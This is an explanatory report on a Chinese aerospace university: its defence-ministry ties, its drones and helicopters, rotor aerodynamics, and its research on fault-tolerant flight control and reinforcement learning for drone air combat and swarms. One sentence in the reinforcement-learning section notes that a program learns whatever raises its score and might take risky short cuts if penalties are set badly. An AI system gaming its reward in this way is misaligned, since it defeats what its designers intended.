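# Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics: drone, helicopter and flight-control research for China's defence

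## The university, the ministry that runs it and its links with AVIC

Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) is a public engineering university in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu province in eastern China. It designs drones, studies helicopters and trains engineers for the country's civil and military aircraft industry. It opened in 1952 as the Nanjing College of Aviation Industry, became the Nanjing Aeronautical Institute in 1956 and took its present name in 1993, according to Times Higher Education's *Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics*. Chinese speakers shorten the name to Nanhang.

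NUAA's *南京航空航天大学本科教育教学审核评估自评报告* (2024), a self-evaluation of its undergraduate teaching, lists 3,609 staff and 36,150 students, including 19,715 undergraduates and 15,766 postgraduates. NUAA (2026) reported 5,101 new undergraduates in its latest intake. The university has 23 colleges, 231 research institutions and 12 national-level key laboratories, according to NUAA's *General Information* (2025). Its colleges include those for automation, electronics, energy and power engineering, astronautics and civil aviation. The College of Aerospace Engineering covers aircraft design and teaches a new degree in intelligent aircraft technology, according to NUAA's *College of Aerospace Engineering* (2025).

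University leaders describe their engineering priorities as the "three machines": helicopters, drones and engines. Much of the work is civil. The ministry that runs NUAA signed agreements with China's civil aviation regulator in 2012 and 2021 to support the university jointly, and made similar arrangements with the Ministry of Education and Jiangsu province in 2018 and 2023.

### MIIT, SASTIND and military-civil fusion

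NUAA is a civilian university, but it reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) rather than the Ministry of Education. MIIT's responsibilities include telecommunications, software and the defence industry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology, which reports to the Central Military Commission.

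This arrangement dates from the 1950s. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, explains that China copied the Soviet practice of giving each ministry its own specialised colleges. In 1961 seven schools, including the Nanjing aeronautical college, came under the state commission for defence science and industry. Two of them later left the group and two others joined. In 1999 the government moved most specialised schools away from their ministries, but the defence group stayed under the commission until 2008, when it passed to the newly created MIIT. The seven are now widely known as the Seven Sons of National Defence.

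English-language accounts often place the Seven Sons under the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the MIIT agency that manages the defence industry, rather than under MIIT itself. SASTIND describes supplying the army as its top priority. Murphy found only one Chinese primary source in which SASTIND administers the universities directly; all the others he reviewed name MIIT. *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contained the same error until the centre corrected it on 5 March 2024. In 2016, however, SASTIND stated that it concentrates its support for higher education on the Seven Sons, which it called "military engineering universities". What the support consists of remains unclear.

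NUAA and the other Seven Sons are among 70 organisations that draw their budgets through MIIT, though Murphy gives no sum for any of them. The ministry also has a say in who runs the university. Its Communist Party committee confirmed Shi Daning and Song Yingdong as vice-presidents on 15 May 2018, after a probationary period, according to NUAA's yearbook. The South China Morning Post also reported the appointment of NUAA's head as a vice-minister of industry.

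Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian research and industry for military ends, and vice versa. Xi Jinping has made it a higher priority, and MIIT has a department to promote it. The policy extends well beyond the Seven Sons. ASPI, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counts at least 68 universities that Chinese officials describe as part of the defence system or that SASTIND supervises. Such supervision may be new for a general university, but NUAA had been a defence-industry school for half a century before Xi took office, and that history probably explains more about its military work than the policy does.

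### How a defence need becomes university work

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) is the state group that builds most Chinese military aircraft, at subsidiaries in Chengdu, Xi'an, Harbin and elsewhere. Neither AVIC nor the PLA runs NUAA, so their needs have to reach the university by other routes, such as a state research programme, a contract, a joint centre or an engineer who works in both places.

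The state chooses fields in which a university should be strong. NUAA has ten "disciplines with defence characteristics", an official designation for subjects useful to the defence industry. It appears to classify its degrees in a similar way. In 2024 NUAA wrote that ten "non-defence" degrees had passed engineering accreditation, which implies that some of the others count as defence degrees. Such a designation is evidence of purpose, but it is far from proof that anyone has commissioned specific work.

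NUAA gets projects through its ministry laboratories. In 2019 the College of Astronautics set up a laboratory for optical sensing in space, which carries MIIT's name. According to NUAA's *Key Laboratory of Space Photoelectric Detection and Perception* (2025), its 40 or so researchers have worked on more than 70 national and provincial projects and supported China's Gaofen, Remote Sensing and Experimental satellite series. They have also won first, second and third prizes in the National Defense Science and Technology Progress Awards. In 2024 the laboratory worked with the China Academy of Space Technology, a state-owned spacecraft maker. This is a fairly complete example of how state programmes connect to industry through a university laboratory, though the industrial partner is from the space sector, not AVIC.

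Murphy reports that more than 150 Chinese universities hold the credentials required for confidential research connected with weapons production, and he warns that some of the results are never published. Foreign databases use these credentials in their risk ratings. NUAA has a "safety (secrecy)" education plan for its students. This is consistent with classified work on campus, but it does not show what level of clearance the university holds.

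Much less information is public about contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined who wins the PLA's AI-related procurement and found that eleven of the fifteen top winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence affiliations. The study treats the Seven Sons as a group, so it does not show what NUAA itself sold. One direct link to the PLA appears in the 2024 self-evaluation's profiles of model students. A 2022 graduate in optoelectronics had led an undergraduate innovation project that was approved as a Central Military Commission project. NUAA did not give the project's subject or budget.

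In the same document, the university makes the much larger claim that it took part in the early research, problem-solving or testing for almost all of China's important aircraft types. Such work would normally require a contract or an assignment from the state. But the claim covers seventy years and the university gives no types, dates or sums, so it is weak evidence for any particular job.

NUAA says more about its joint centres. It has 15 "collaborative education platforms" with leading firms, including AVIC's Chengdu plant and COMAC, the state-owned airliner maker. MIIT has chosen five of these platforms as models for other universities. One of the five is an intelligent manufacturing base that NUAA shares with the Chengdu plant. NUAA and the plant held a launch and awards ceremony for a joint platform in 2019. NUAA also has an avionics platform with AVIC's China Aeronautical Radio Electronics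 Research Institute.

The method at many of these sites runs as follows:

- The company picks a problem from its own development or production work.
- An academic supervisor turns the problem into a project that students can manage.
- Students work on it inside the company, with one supervisor from each side.

Of NUAA's 330 off-campus placement sites, 135 work this way. NUAA said its students carried out more than 300 projects with companies each year, and that these had solved more than 100 technical problems for the firms. The joint centres are agreements between named parties, so they are firmer evidence than a shared label. However, they are primarily training agreements, and NUAA gives no contract value for them.

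Staff also move between the university and industry. NUAA has sent young lecturers to work in industry for ten summers in a row, and has set up bases for them with AVIC's Chengdu, Xi'an and Harbin plants. In return, 468 company specialists, some of them chief designers of aircraft or spacecraft, serve as "industry professors" and practical supervisors. It is not clear how many of them work for AVIC.

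Graduates are probably NUAA's largest link to the defence industry. CSET found that China's state-owned defence companies directly hired about 6,000 graduates of 29 leading universities in 2019, and that three quarters of them, or roughly 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees. NUAA reported in 2024 that more than 40 per cent of its graduates go into defence, and it describes defence employment as the "main body" of its careers strategy.

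The 40 per cent figure may cover only graduates who take jobs, since about half of NUAA's bachelor's graduates go on to further study. "Defence" is also a much wider category than AVIC. For example, one of the model graduates in the self-evaluation turned down better-paid offers in eastern China in 2020 to assemble and balance engine rotors at a plant in Guizhou. Her employer belongs to the Aero Engine Corporation of China, a separate state group.

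Joint patents are one sign that university research reaches industry. Murphy cites a 2022 study by Wang and Zhang, who found a steady rise in patents that the Seven Sons share with defence companies, especially since 2010. Unlike a graduate's first job, a joint patent records a specific piece of shared work, but this count too covers all seven universities together.

The most frequently cited links between NUAA and AVIC are alumni, and there is good evidence for them. NUAA names as alumni Lin Zuoming, a former chairman of AVIC, and Wu Ximing, chief designer of the Z-10 attack helicopter. Other lists also credit Wu with the Z-11 and Z-19 helicopters, but NUAA mentions only the Z-10. Both men have returned to give public lectures to students. Their careers show that AVIC drew some of its leaders from NUAA's graduates, but not whether it paid NUAA for research. NUAA also formed an alliance for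 political and patriotic education with ten state defence groups and COMAC, but shared membership doesn't necessarily lead to research.

### The AG600 amphibious aircraft

The AG600 is a large amphibious aircraft for fighting forest fires and rescuing people at sea. AVIC's general-aviation subsidiary builds it, and it first flew in December 2017. The common description of NUAA's innovation centre as "co-developing" the aircraft with that subsidiary comes from the university's own publicity. The only contribution the university specifies there is work on the engine cooling systems.

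It is safer to say that NUAA contributed to engine cooling on an aircraft that AVIC led than to say that it "co-developed" the aircraft. Cooling is a real engineering task on an aircraft with four turboprop engines, but it is one subsystem among many, and the evidence does not support the shared responsibility for the whole design that "co-developed" suggests. The claim comes with no contract or sum, so it is impossible to tell whether AVIC paid for the work directly or a state research programme did.

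The AG600's chief designer, Huang Lingcai, is also an NUAA graduate, and the university lists him among the alumni who lecture to its students. He designed the aircraft as an AVIC engineer, so his degree is not part of NUAA's contribution to it and, even alongside the cooling work, does not make the AG600 a joint programme.

### The laboratory with results on the C919, Y-20 and J-20

NUAA has made a stronger claim about military aircraft in describing the work of a materials laboratory. In *Key Laboratory of Aerospace Information Materials and Physics MIIT* (16 May 2025), the university reported that the laboratory had won 66 new national and provincial research projects in three years, with funding of 33.49 million yuan ($4.6 million), and that "several achievements" had passed validation on three new aircraft.

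| Aircraft | Type | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| C919 | Civil airliner | COMAC |
| Y-20 | Military transport | AVIC's Xi'an subsidiary |
| J-20 | Stealth fighter | AVIC's Chengdu subsidiary |

The laboratory's 58 researchers design new materials and work on sensor materials and optoelectronic devices, which convert between light and electrical signals. NUAA lists national defence among the needs it serves. The laboratory's director is Shi Daning, which is also the name of one of the two vice-presidents MIIT's party committee confirmed in 2018.

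The 33.49 million yuan averages about 507,000 yuan, or some $70,000, for each of the 66 projects. That is about the size of an academic research grant and far below the cost of developing equipment for a fighter. NUAA also describes the projects as national and provincial, which suggests the money came from government programmes, not orders from AVIC or COMAC.

"Validated" is harder to interpret, since it could mean that a sensor flew on a test aircraft or that a material sample passed a trial for one of the three programmes. NUAA did not name the achievements or the tests, or link them to the 66 projects, so the results may well come from earlier work. If the claim is accurate, somebody at the Xi'an and Chengdu plants, or at a supplier to them, must have worked with the laboratory or at least tried its results. NUAA has training bases at both plants, which makes a direct connection plausible,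 but no public contract or test report confirms it.

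## The drones and helicopters it has worked on

NUAA has designed whole drones as well as parts for other makers' aircraft, and some of its drones were used in state military programmes. It began drone research in 1958. NUAA (2026) lists nuclear-test sampling aircraft, reconnaissance drones and helicopters among the types it has developed since.

Its UAV Research Institute dates from 1979. Beihang University in Beijing opened a drone institute earlier, on 4 December 1978, according to Beihang's *Institute of Unmanned Systems*, although some accounts call the Nanjing institute the first of its kind in China.

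### Target drones and nuclear sampling

The best-known aircraft in the programme is the Chang Kong-1, a jet-powered target drone that flies like an enemy aircraft so that fighter pilots and missile crews can practise shooting at it. China had relied on the Soviet La-17 for this, and when relations with Moscow broke down, an air force team began work on a replacement based on it. The Chang Kong-1 first flew in December 1966, and NUAA later took over its development.

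The drone is about 8.4 metres long, weighs roughly two tonnes and flies at around 900 kilometres an hour. It has no wheels, so it takes off from a trolley on a runway, lifting away at about 275 kilometres an hour. If it survives the exercise, it lands on its belly, and the engine housing under the fuselage takes the impact. The PLA adopted it, and in the 1980s NUAA added low-flying and more manoeuvrable versions to imitate aircraft that approach below radar coverage or turn hard to escape a missile.

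Another version collected samples from nuclear test clouds. The cloud from an explosion in the atmosphere contains particles of the bomb. Chemists can compare the unburnt uranium or plutonium with the fission products to work out what share of the fuel reacted, and from that estimate the power of the explosion. Chinese pilots had gathered this material by flying through the clouds, which exposed them to radiation. The drone carried collectors under its wings and made those flights unnecessary.

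The drone first collected samples from a nuclear test in 1977. China held its last atmospheric test in October 1980, so the drone did this work for only about three years. It is the clearest example of an NUAA aircraft doing a specific job for China's weapons programme.

### Reconnaissance drones and unmanned helicopters

Reliable information about the later models is much scarcer. Encyclopedia's *NUAA UAV* (2022), an entry taken from an open wiki, describes 13 of them but relies partly on forum threads, so the details below are unconfirmed.

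| Aircraft | Date given | Reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Flute | 1999 | Launch by hydraulic catapult, recovery in a net |
| Long Arrow | 2006 | Jet engine, with a fibreglass air inlet to reduce radar reflections |
| Clouded Leopard | 2007 | Semi-automatic runway landing instead of a parachute |
| Administer Shadow | 2009 | Experimental; drops its outer wings to fly faster |
| Cloud Swallow | 2012 | Already in service, user not named |
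| FY-E | 2014 | Fast jet for reconnaissance and for marking targets for laser-guided weapons |

The last two rows are somewhat better supported than the others. The entry's source for the Cloud Swallow is publicity for NUAA's 60th anniversary, and its source for the FY-E is a report on the People's Daily website. Neither source establishes who bought the aircraft or how many NUAA built.

The entry also credits NUAA with three drones in the BZK series and says army reconnaissance battalions use one of them. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, includes no BZK model in the NUAA chapter of its report *Taking Flight* (2025). A claim that the PLA received six NUAA decoy drones designed to confuse airborne radar comes from a forum thread. Neither claim is reliable evidence of a sale.

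NUAA's unmanned helicopters need neither a runway nor a catapult, and they can hover over a target. One of them, the Soar Bird, dates from the 1990s and weighed under 300 kilograms. It is unclear whether it entered military service.

### From university workshops to state groups

*Taking Flight* found that universities supplied many of the PLA's drones in the late 20th century, and that state-owned groups have since put far more resources into producing them. NUAA was one of several universities that supplied drones. Beihang developed two drone systems and won two first prizes for them in the National Science and Technology Progress awards.

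A university could probably manage this while the armed forces wanted modest numbers of fairly simple aircraft. Large drones with weapons and satellite links need production lines, supply chains and years of maintenance, which a state manufacturer such as AVIC is much better suited to provide. AVIC also continues to bring out new designs, including a drone with solar panels on its wings and a retractable camera, which Janes reported on in June 2026. Janes thought it probably built on an earlier hydrogen-powered drone that Tsinghua University had helped to develop.

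NUAA's likely role today is similar: it can supply designs, test methods and solutions to particular problems, and leave mass production to others. One recent project shows what this can look like. The PLA Air Force Aviation University put forward joint work with NUAA for a 2026 science prize in Jilin province. The project concerns small groups of drones on long-range missions, and its summary lists:

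- drone designs for surveillance and for strikes
- a laser device that measures distance and helps a drone avoid obstacles
- a method for people to command the group
- ways to recover small drones by docking, and to schedule the recovery of several at once.

Recovery matters because a small drone may not carry enough fuel to get home. A larger aircraft can pick it up by trailing a device on a cable for the drone to dock with. But the cable swings in the larger aircraft's wake, so the drone and the device are both moving. NUAA received a patent in November 2025 for controlling the path of such a device. Its inventors, Su Zikang and Jing Xianyong, are the first two people named on the prize project. A related patent covers a side-mounted arm that catches a drone, with an electric motor to brake it.

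This is stronger evidence of military work than the list of drone models, because a PLA institution names NUAA as its partner. But it is a prize nomination, so it presents the work favourably. The summary mentions a test platform and better training for personnel but does not identify a drone in operational service.

### The 2026 pilot platform

In May 2026 MIIT included NUAA's "Advanced Offensive and Defensive Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Platform" in a programme meant to move research from the laboratory into production. The university's UAV Research Institute leads the project, which was one of four chosen in aviation equipment. NUAA described the project's purpose as engineering verification and rapid commercialisation.

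A pilot-scale platform is a facility with equipment, test sites and staff, rather than a particular aircraft. It takes a product that works as a prototype and finds out whether a factory could make it reliably. MIIT's notice on pilot-scale platforms (2025) sets out five kinds of check:

- **Design:** whether measures such as structural strength meet the requirements for a final design.
- **Function and performance:** whether the product works reliably in the conditions it will face.
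- **Process:** whether the materials, equipment and manufacturing steps are suitable.
- **Compatibility:** whether the hardware and software work together.
- **Production:** whether a factory can make it in quantity at a reasonable cost.

Pilot testing a drone could mean replacing a hand-built wing with one that workers can mould repeatedly, then testing several copies to see whether they all fly the same way. Fu and Hu (2026), in *数量全省第一 杭州6家中试平台入选工信部重点培育名单*, cited research finding that 80 per cent of pilot-tested inventions succeeded in industry, compared with 30 per cent of others. They did not identify the research, and the pilot-tested inventions may have been more promising to begin with.

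The programme has three levels. Provincial authorities keep a reserve of platforms, MIIT selects some of these for "key cultivation", and the strongest can later become national platforms. MIIT selected NUAA for the middle level. To enter the reserve, a platform needs equipment that cost at least 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), at least five full-time technical or managerial staff, and annual income from pilot services of 10 million yuan or 5 per cent of its parent organisation's main revenue. It must also have served at least five companies.

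If MIIT applied these rules to NUAA, the platform already had outside customers when it was chosen. NUAA has not named them, and they need not be military. The notice requires platforms to offer a public service, and its aims for aviation are mainly civil: large airliners, commercial engines, electric and hydrogen aircraft, and safety tests for drones. A platform for "offensive and defensive" drones does not fit that list well, but the programme does not exclude defence, since the notice's section on basic components cites the defence industry's needs.

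NUAA does not explain the phrase "offensive and defensive", which could refer to attack drones, systems that protect against them, or both. The phrase suggests a military purpose more directly than most of NUAA's public descriptions do, but it does not identify a weapon or a buyer.

The May list was also only preliminary. MIIT released it on 22 May, according to Seetao's trade-news report *State Grid's two platforms selected by the Ministry of Industry and Information* (2026). Fu and Hu reported that the ministry had published the list for this second batch by 14 July, but it is not clear whether NUAA's platform was on it. The programme has since moved on to a third batch, whose preliminary selections Inner Mongolia Daily (2026) reported in early December.

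### The rotor laboratory and the problem of uneven lift

NUAA's helicopter research centres on a national key laboratory for rotor dynamics, the study of how rotor blades move, bend and vibrate. The field's central problem is that the blades meet the air at very different speeds when a helicopter flies forward.

Take a rotor whose blade tips move at 210 metres per second, on a helicopter that flies at 70 metres per second (about 250 kilometres an hour). On one side the blade moves forward, in the direction of flight, so the two speeds add up and the tip meets the air at 280 metres per second. On the other side the blade moves backward, and its tip meets the air at only 140. At any point on the blade, the speed is:

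U = 210x + 70 sin ψ

Here x is the distance from the hub as a fraction of the blade's length, and ψ is the blade's rotation angle, measured from the tail. Sin ψ is 1 on the advancing side and −1 on the retreating side.

Lift depends on dynamic pressure, which is half the air density multiplied by the square of the speed. At sea level, the dynamic pressure is about 48,000 pascals at the advancing tip and 12,000 at the retreating tip, a fourfold difference because the advancing tip moves through the air twice as fast. The imbalance is greater closer to the hub.

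| Position on the blade | Advancing speed (m/s) | Retreating speed (m/s) | Ratio of dynamic pressures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tip | 280 | 140 | 4 |
| Three-quarters of the way out | 227.5 | 87.5 | 6.8 |
| Halfway out | 175 | 35 | 25 |

Air flows from the back edge to the front over the inner third of the retreating blade, so that part produces little useful lift. With rigid blades at a fixed angle, the advancing side would produce much more lift than the retreating side, and the helicopter would roll over.

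**Flapping** solves part of the problem. Hinges or flexible joints let each blade move up and down. The advancing blade has more lift, so it rises and meets the air at a shallower angle, which reduces its lift. The retreating blade sinks and meets the air at a steeper angle. An upward speed of 10 metres per second reduces the angle at the advancing tip by about 2 degrees. The same speed downward adds about 4 degrees at the retreating tip, where the air is slower.

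A blade reaches its highest point roughly a quarter of a turn after the strongest upward push, so the rotor tilts up at the front, which would slow the helicopter down. To correct this, a mechanism called a swashplate changes each blade's angle during every turn, making it smaller on the advancing side and larger on the retreating side. This adjustment, called **cyclic pitch**, evens out the lift and lets the pilot tilt the rotor forward again.

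The retreating blade can compensate only up to a point. To match the lift at the advancing tip, the retreating tip needs four times the lift coefficient, a measure of the lift a wing section produces at a given dynamic pressure. If the advancing tip works at 0.3, the retreating tip needs 1.2, which is close to the maximum for many blade sections. Beyond that maximum, the airflow separates from the blade and the blade stalls.

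The stall is particularly violent on a rotor because the blade's angle changes so quickly. On every turn, the blade can briefly pass its normal stalling angle while a vortex forms at its front edge. The vortex adds lift at first, then moves back across the blade and leaves it. Lift then drops sharply and the blade twists nose-down, which puts a heavy load on the control rods.

Even without a stall, the changing forces cause vibration. A rotor with a 6-metre radius and a tip speed of 210 metres per second turns about 5.6 times a second. If it has four identical blades, the hub shakes the cabin mainly at four times that rate, or about 22 times a second. Designers have to keep the fuselage's natural frequencies away from this rate, or the shaking grows.

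Changing the rotor's speed doesn't remove the limit. A faster rotor delays stall on the retreating blade, but the advancing tip already moves at about 82 per cent of the speed of sound, and more speed would bring shock waves, drag and noise. A slower rotor makes the retreating blade stall sooner.

### The Qizhi-5 tilt-rotor

A tilt-rotor avoids much of this problem by turning its rotors forward after take-off, so that they work as propellers while wings provide the lift. Zhao Qijun, an NUAA professor who specialises in rotor aerodynamics, founded a company that has built an unmanned tilt-rotor, the Qizhi-5. NUAA (2026) reported that it first flew in public on 1 August 2026, at a test base in Chuzhou, Anhui province. The drone weighs 1.5 tonnes and can carry 300 kilograms. NUAA says it has a range of 1,900 kilometres and a top speed of 450 kilometres an hour.

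At that speed, the rotor in the earlier example would be close to unusable on an ordinary helicopter. Its advancing tip would meet the air at 335 metres per second, almost the speed of sound, and its retreating tip at 85, so the dynamic pressure at the advancing tip would be more than fifteen times higher. When the same rotor faces forward, air passes through it evenly and each tip moves through the air at about 244 metres per second all the way round. The difficult stage is the change from one position to the other, when the rotors and wings share the aircraft's weight.

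In the demonstration, the Qizhi-5 took off, hovered, manoeuvred and landed under automatic control. NUAA said all key parameters met the design requirements, but it did not say how fast the drone flew or whether it turned its rotors fully forward. The speed and range are therefore best read as specifications until fuller test results appear. NUAA calls the drone "NUAA-developed" in its headline, although Zhao's company, Qizhi Aviation Technology, developed it. The university presents the project as commercial and names no military customer.

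## Research on autonomy and intelligent flight control

An unmanned aircraft stays in the air by repeating four steps many times a second. Sensors measure its rotation, acceleration, airspeed and position. Software combines these measurements into an estimate of what the aircraft is doing. A controller compares the estimate with what the aircraft should be doing and calculates a correction. Actuators, usually small motors, then move the control surfaces or change the speed of the rotors.

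If a gust tips a drone to the right, its gyroscopes detect the roll and the controller moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, to roll it back. The same control loop can carry out larger decisions, such as where to turn or how close to fly to another drone.

NUAA researchers study fault-tolerant control, which keeps an aircraft stable after a sensor or actuator has partly failed. Others train programs to choose manoeuvres or coordinate several drones. Much of this work takes place in the College of Automation Engineering, though the computer science college also studies drone groups.

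### Fault-tolerant control

Jiang Bin leads the university's research group on fault diagnosis and fault-tolerant control. His NUAA faculty profile, *Jiang Bin*, lists applications to helicopters, satellites and high-speed trains, and a second-class National Natural Science Award. The undated profile gives his post as vice-president, so it does not confirm that he is now president.

The group's central problem is easiest to see in a small example. The numbers here are illustrative and the aircraft is much simpler than a real one. Its roll rate changes as follows:

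dp/dt = −2p + 5λu

Here p is the roll rate in degrees per second, u is the command to the actuator, and λ is the actuator's remaining effectiveness, from 1 (healthy) to 0 (no effect). The term −2p represents the air's resistance to the roll. Once the roll rate settles, dp/dt is zero and p = 2.5λu.

Suppose the aircraft should roll at 10 degrees per second:

| Situation | λ | Command u | Steady roll rate |
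|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy actuator | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Fault, same command | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fault, corrected command | 0.6 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Fault, actuator limited to 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 9 |

The controller needs λ to make the correction, but no sensor measures it directly. One solution is to run a model of the healthy aircraft alongside the real one and calculate the difference between them, called the residual.

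Say the actuator loses 40 per cent of its effect while the aircraft is rolling steadily at 10 degrees per second. The healthy model predicts no change, but the real roll rate starts to fall by 8 degrees per second every second. Rearranging the equation gives the answer:

λ = (dp/dt + 2p) / 5u = (−8 + 20) / 20 = 0.6

A real gyroscope's signal is noisy, and calculating its rate of change makes the noise worse. Practical systems therefore use an observer, a running model that adjusts its estimate a little with each new measurement. They also need enough movement to learn from, because when u is zero, the actuator has no effect on the equation and the data contain no information about λ.

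*A Hybrid VMD-Transformer-BiLSTM Framework with Cross-Attention Fusion for Aileron Fault Diagnosis* explains that many systems declare a fault only when the residual passes a set threshold. A low threshold may cause false alarms during gusts, but raising it to avoid them leaves the aircraft flying longer with an uncorrected fault.

A wrong estimate of λ leads to a wrong command. If λ is really 0.6 but the controller estimates 0.8, it sends a command of 5 and the aircraft rolls at only 7.5 degrees per second. If it estimates 0.5, it sends 8 and, provided the actuator can go that far, the aircraft rolls too fast, at 12 degrees per second.

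A poor model often causes false alarms or missed faults, according to *Low-sample supervised fault diagnosis for fixed-wing UAVs*. In the example, suppose the air resists the roll more than the designer thought, and the true term is −2.5p. A healthy aircraft with a command of 4 then settles at 8 degrees per second, and the controller estimates λ as 0.8. Raising the command to 5 restores the target of 10, but the drone reports a fault it doesn't have and might abandon its mission.

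A faulty sensor is more dangerous than a damaged actuator. A gyroscope that reads 6 degrees per second when the aircraft is rolling at 10 gives the same steady reading as the actuator fault. The controller would raise the command to 6.67, and the aircraft would roll at almost 17 degrees per second while the gyroscope showed 10. A second gyroscope, or a separate measurement of the bank angle, would help tell the two faults apart.

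Most autopilots would also correct some of these errors without estimating λ, by increasing the command while the measured roll rate stayed too low. Estimating λ mainly makes the correction faster and gives a warning when the target is out of reach. If the estimate shows that the aircraft can reach only 9 degrees per second, the autopilot can plan a gentler turn or use other control surfaces. *NMPC-based Unified Posture Manipulation and Thrust Vectoring for Agile and Fault-Tolerant Flight* (2025) describes a similar scheme for six-rotor drones, which estimates the health of each actuator from residuals and then redistributes the thrust.

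Jiang's group has extended the idea to several aircraft. UTIAS's *Journals*, a publication list from a flight laboratory at the University of Toronto, includes papers from 2016 and 2018 that Jiang co-wrote on groups of "3-DOF helicopters" with actuator faults. These are usually laboratory devices with two propellers on an arm fixed to a stand. The 2018 paper also covers actuator limits like the one in the example. If one aircraft in a formation can roll at only 9 degrees per second, the others may have to turn more slowly to stay with it.

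dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 book on fault-tolerant control of drone groups by Ziquan Yu, Youmin Zhang, Jiang and Chun-Yi Su. Jiang also holds a patent, *Cascade observer-based robust fault-tolerant control systems and methods*, for aircraft that take off and land vertically. These publications establish a long research programme in a field with obvious military uses, but a patent does not show that an aircraft maker adopted the method.

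### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The program flies thousands of simulated missions and gradually favours the choices that worked, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for every situation.

In *AC-MASAC*, a 2026 paper from Guangdong University of Technology, Liu, Dai and colleagues trained a simulated formation in which one drone leads and the others follow.

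- **State:** the situation the drones are in. The lead drone receives its position, speed and heading, the position of its target and a signal that an obstacle is near.
- **Action:** what the drone does next. The lead drone chooses how quickly to turn and to speed up or slow down, and does so every tenth of a second.
- **Reward:** a score for the result. The lead drone gains 1,000 points when it comes within 40 metres of its target and loses 500 if it gets within 20 metres of an obstacle. It also loses a small amount at each step, in proportion to its distance from the target.

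The program tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is normally between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues set it at 0.99. At ten steps a second, a reward of 1,000 points is discounted to about 366 if it is ten seconds away and to less than 7 if it is fifty seconds away. A distant target therefore provides almost no guidance, so the small distance penalty at every step is useful.

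The choice of rewards matters a great deal because the program learns whatever behaviour raises its score, even if the designer wanted something else. If the penalty for hitting an obstacle were too small, for instance, the program might learn to take risky short cuts.

### Simulated air combat

*Intelligent maneuver decision-making for UAVs using the TD3–LSTM reinforcement learning algorithm* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to one-on-one air combat. All four authors work in NUAA's College of Automation Engineering. Their simulated drone wins if it keeps its opponent within a set distance and angle for a minimum time.

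The program receives twelve numbers describing the two aircraft and outputs three commands, two for the forces on the drone and one for its roll angle. The rewards favour a good position relative to the opponent, and a separate ten-point penalty is meant to keep the drone between 1 and 12 kilometres high and at least 200 metres from the other aircraft. The printed formula applies this penalty inside those limits instead of outside them, presumably because of a misprint.

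The learning method, TD3, uses one neural network to choose actions and two others to estimate the discounted return from each action. Such estimates tend to be too high, because the program is more likely to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. TD3 reduces this error by using the lower of the two estimates. If an action earns 1 point now and the networks value what follows at 12 and 9, the program uses 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gives a total of 9.91 instead of 12.88.

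Zhou and colleagues added an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from earlier moments, so that the program could use the aircraft's recent movements as well as their current positions. They also allowed for errors in where each aircraft ends up after a manoeuvre, and gave recent observations more weight when estimating those errors.

They tested the program against four kinds of opponent:

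| Opponent | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Flies straight at constant speed | The drone wins |
| Flies in a circle | The drone wins on its second attempt to hold position |
| Follows expert rules | The drone wins after slower, less steady training |
| Picks manoeuvres with a genetic algorithm, which improves options by repeated selection | The drone wins after the slowest training |

The paper shows that the program can learn useful manoeuvres in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the method with another algorithm, or even with TD3 without the LSTM, so there is no evidence that it is better than others. They also gave no win rate. A drone that won 80 per cent of its fights would have about a 41 per cent chance of winning four in a row, so the four victories shown are weak evidence of reliability, particularly if Zhou and colleagues chose which fights to show. The main text names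 no funder or military customer.

### Groups of drones

Coordination is harder to learn because each drone, as it learns, changes the situation for the others. A follower may learn to keep its distance from a lead drone that turns slowly, but the lead drone may then learn to turn faster. A common solution is to train all the drones together with information about the whole group, then have each one fly using only what it can observe or receive.

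*Research on Swarm Control Based on Complementary Collaboration* (2025), from NUAA's College of Computer Science and Technology, deals with groups of different types of drone, using forest firefighting as an example. One drone might have better sensors and another a more reliable radio, so giving them identical instructions would waste some of their abilities.

The method first collects data from the drones' interactions with their surroundings and identifies how each type behaves. It then assigns tasks based on each drone's sensing accuracy and capabilities. The drones' networks also learn by imitating expert behaviour, so they don't have to learn everything by trial and error.

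Training reduces disagreement between a drone's own view and the picture for the whole group, and between different drones. Adjustable weights set how much each kind of disagreement counts, and the drones must also end up at specified distances from one another. Servers on command vehicles adjust the model in the short term, while cloud servers improve it over a longer period.

The abstract reports "high formation stability and integrity" but gives no figures and mentions no flight test. The firefighting example is civilian, but a military group of mixed drones would face many of the same problems.

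Chao Yan, an associate professor in the automation college, also works on reinforcement learning and drone swarms. He received his doctorate in 2023 from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, according to his biography in *GaussFly* (2026), a paper he co-wrote with Jiaping Xiao of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and others. The doctorate is a personal link to a military institution, but not evidence that the PLA funds his work at NUAA.

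### From simulation to flight

A simulator makes learning possible because the program can crash thousands of times without damaging a real aircraft. But the program learns to fly the simulated aircraft, so it also adapts to any unrealistic features that aircraft has.

Zhou and colleagues represented each aircraft as a moving point. Their equations treat roll angle as a direct command, so the simulated drone can bank instantly. A real drone that rolls at 90 degrees per second needs two seconds to go from a steep left bank to a steep right one, and at 250 metres per second it travels half a kilometre in that time. The model also has no ailerons or actuators, so it cannot represent the faults that Jiang's group studies. A program trained this way could command a damaged aircraft to make a turn it cannot make.

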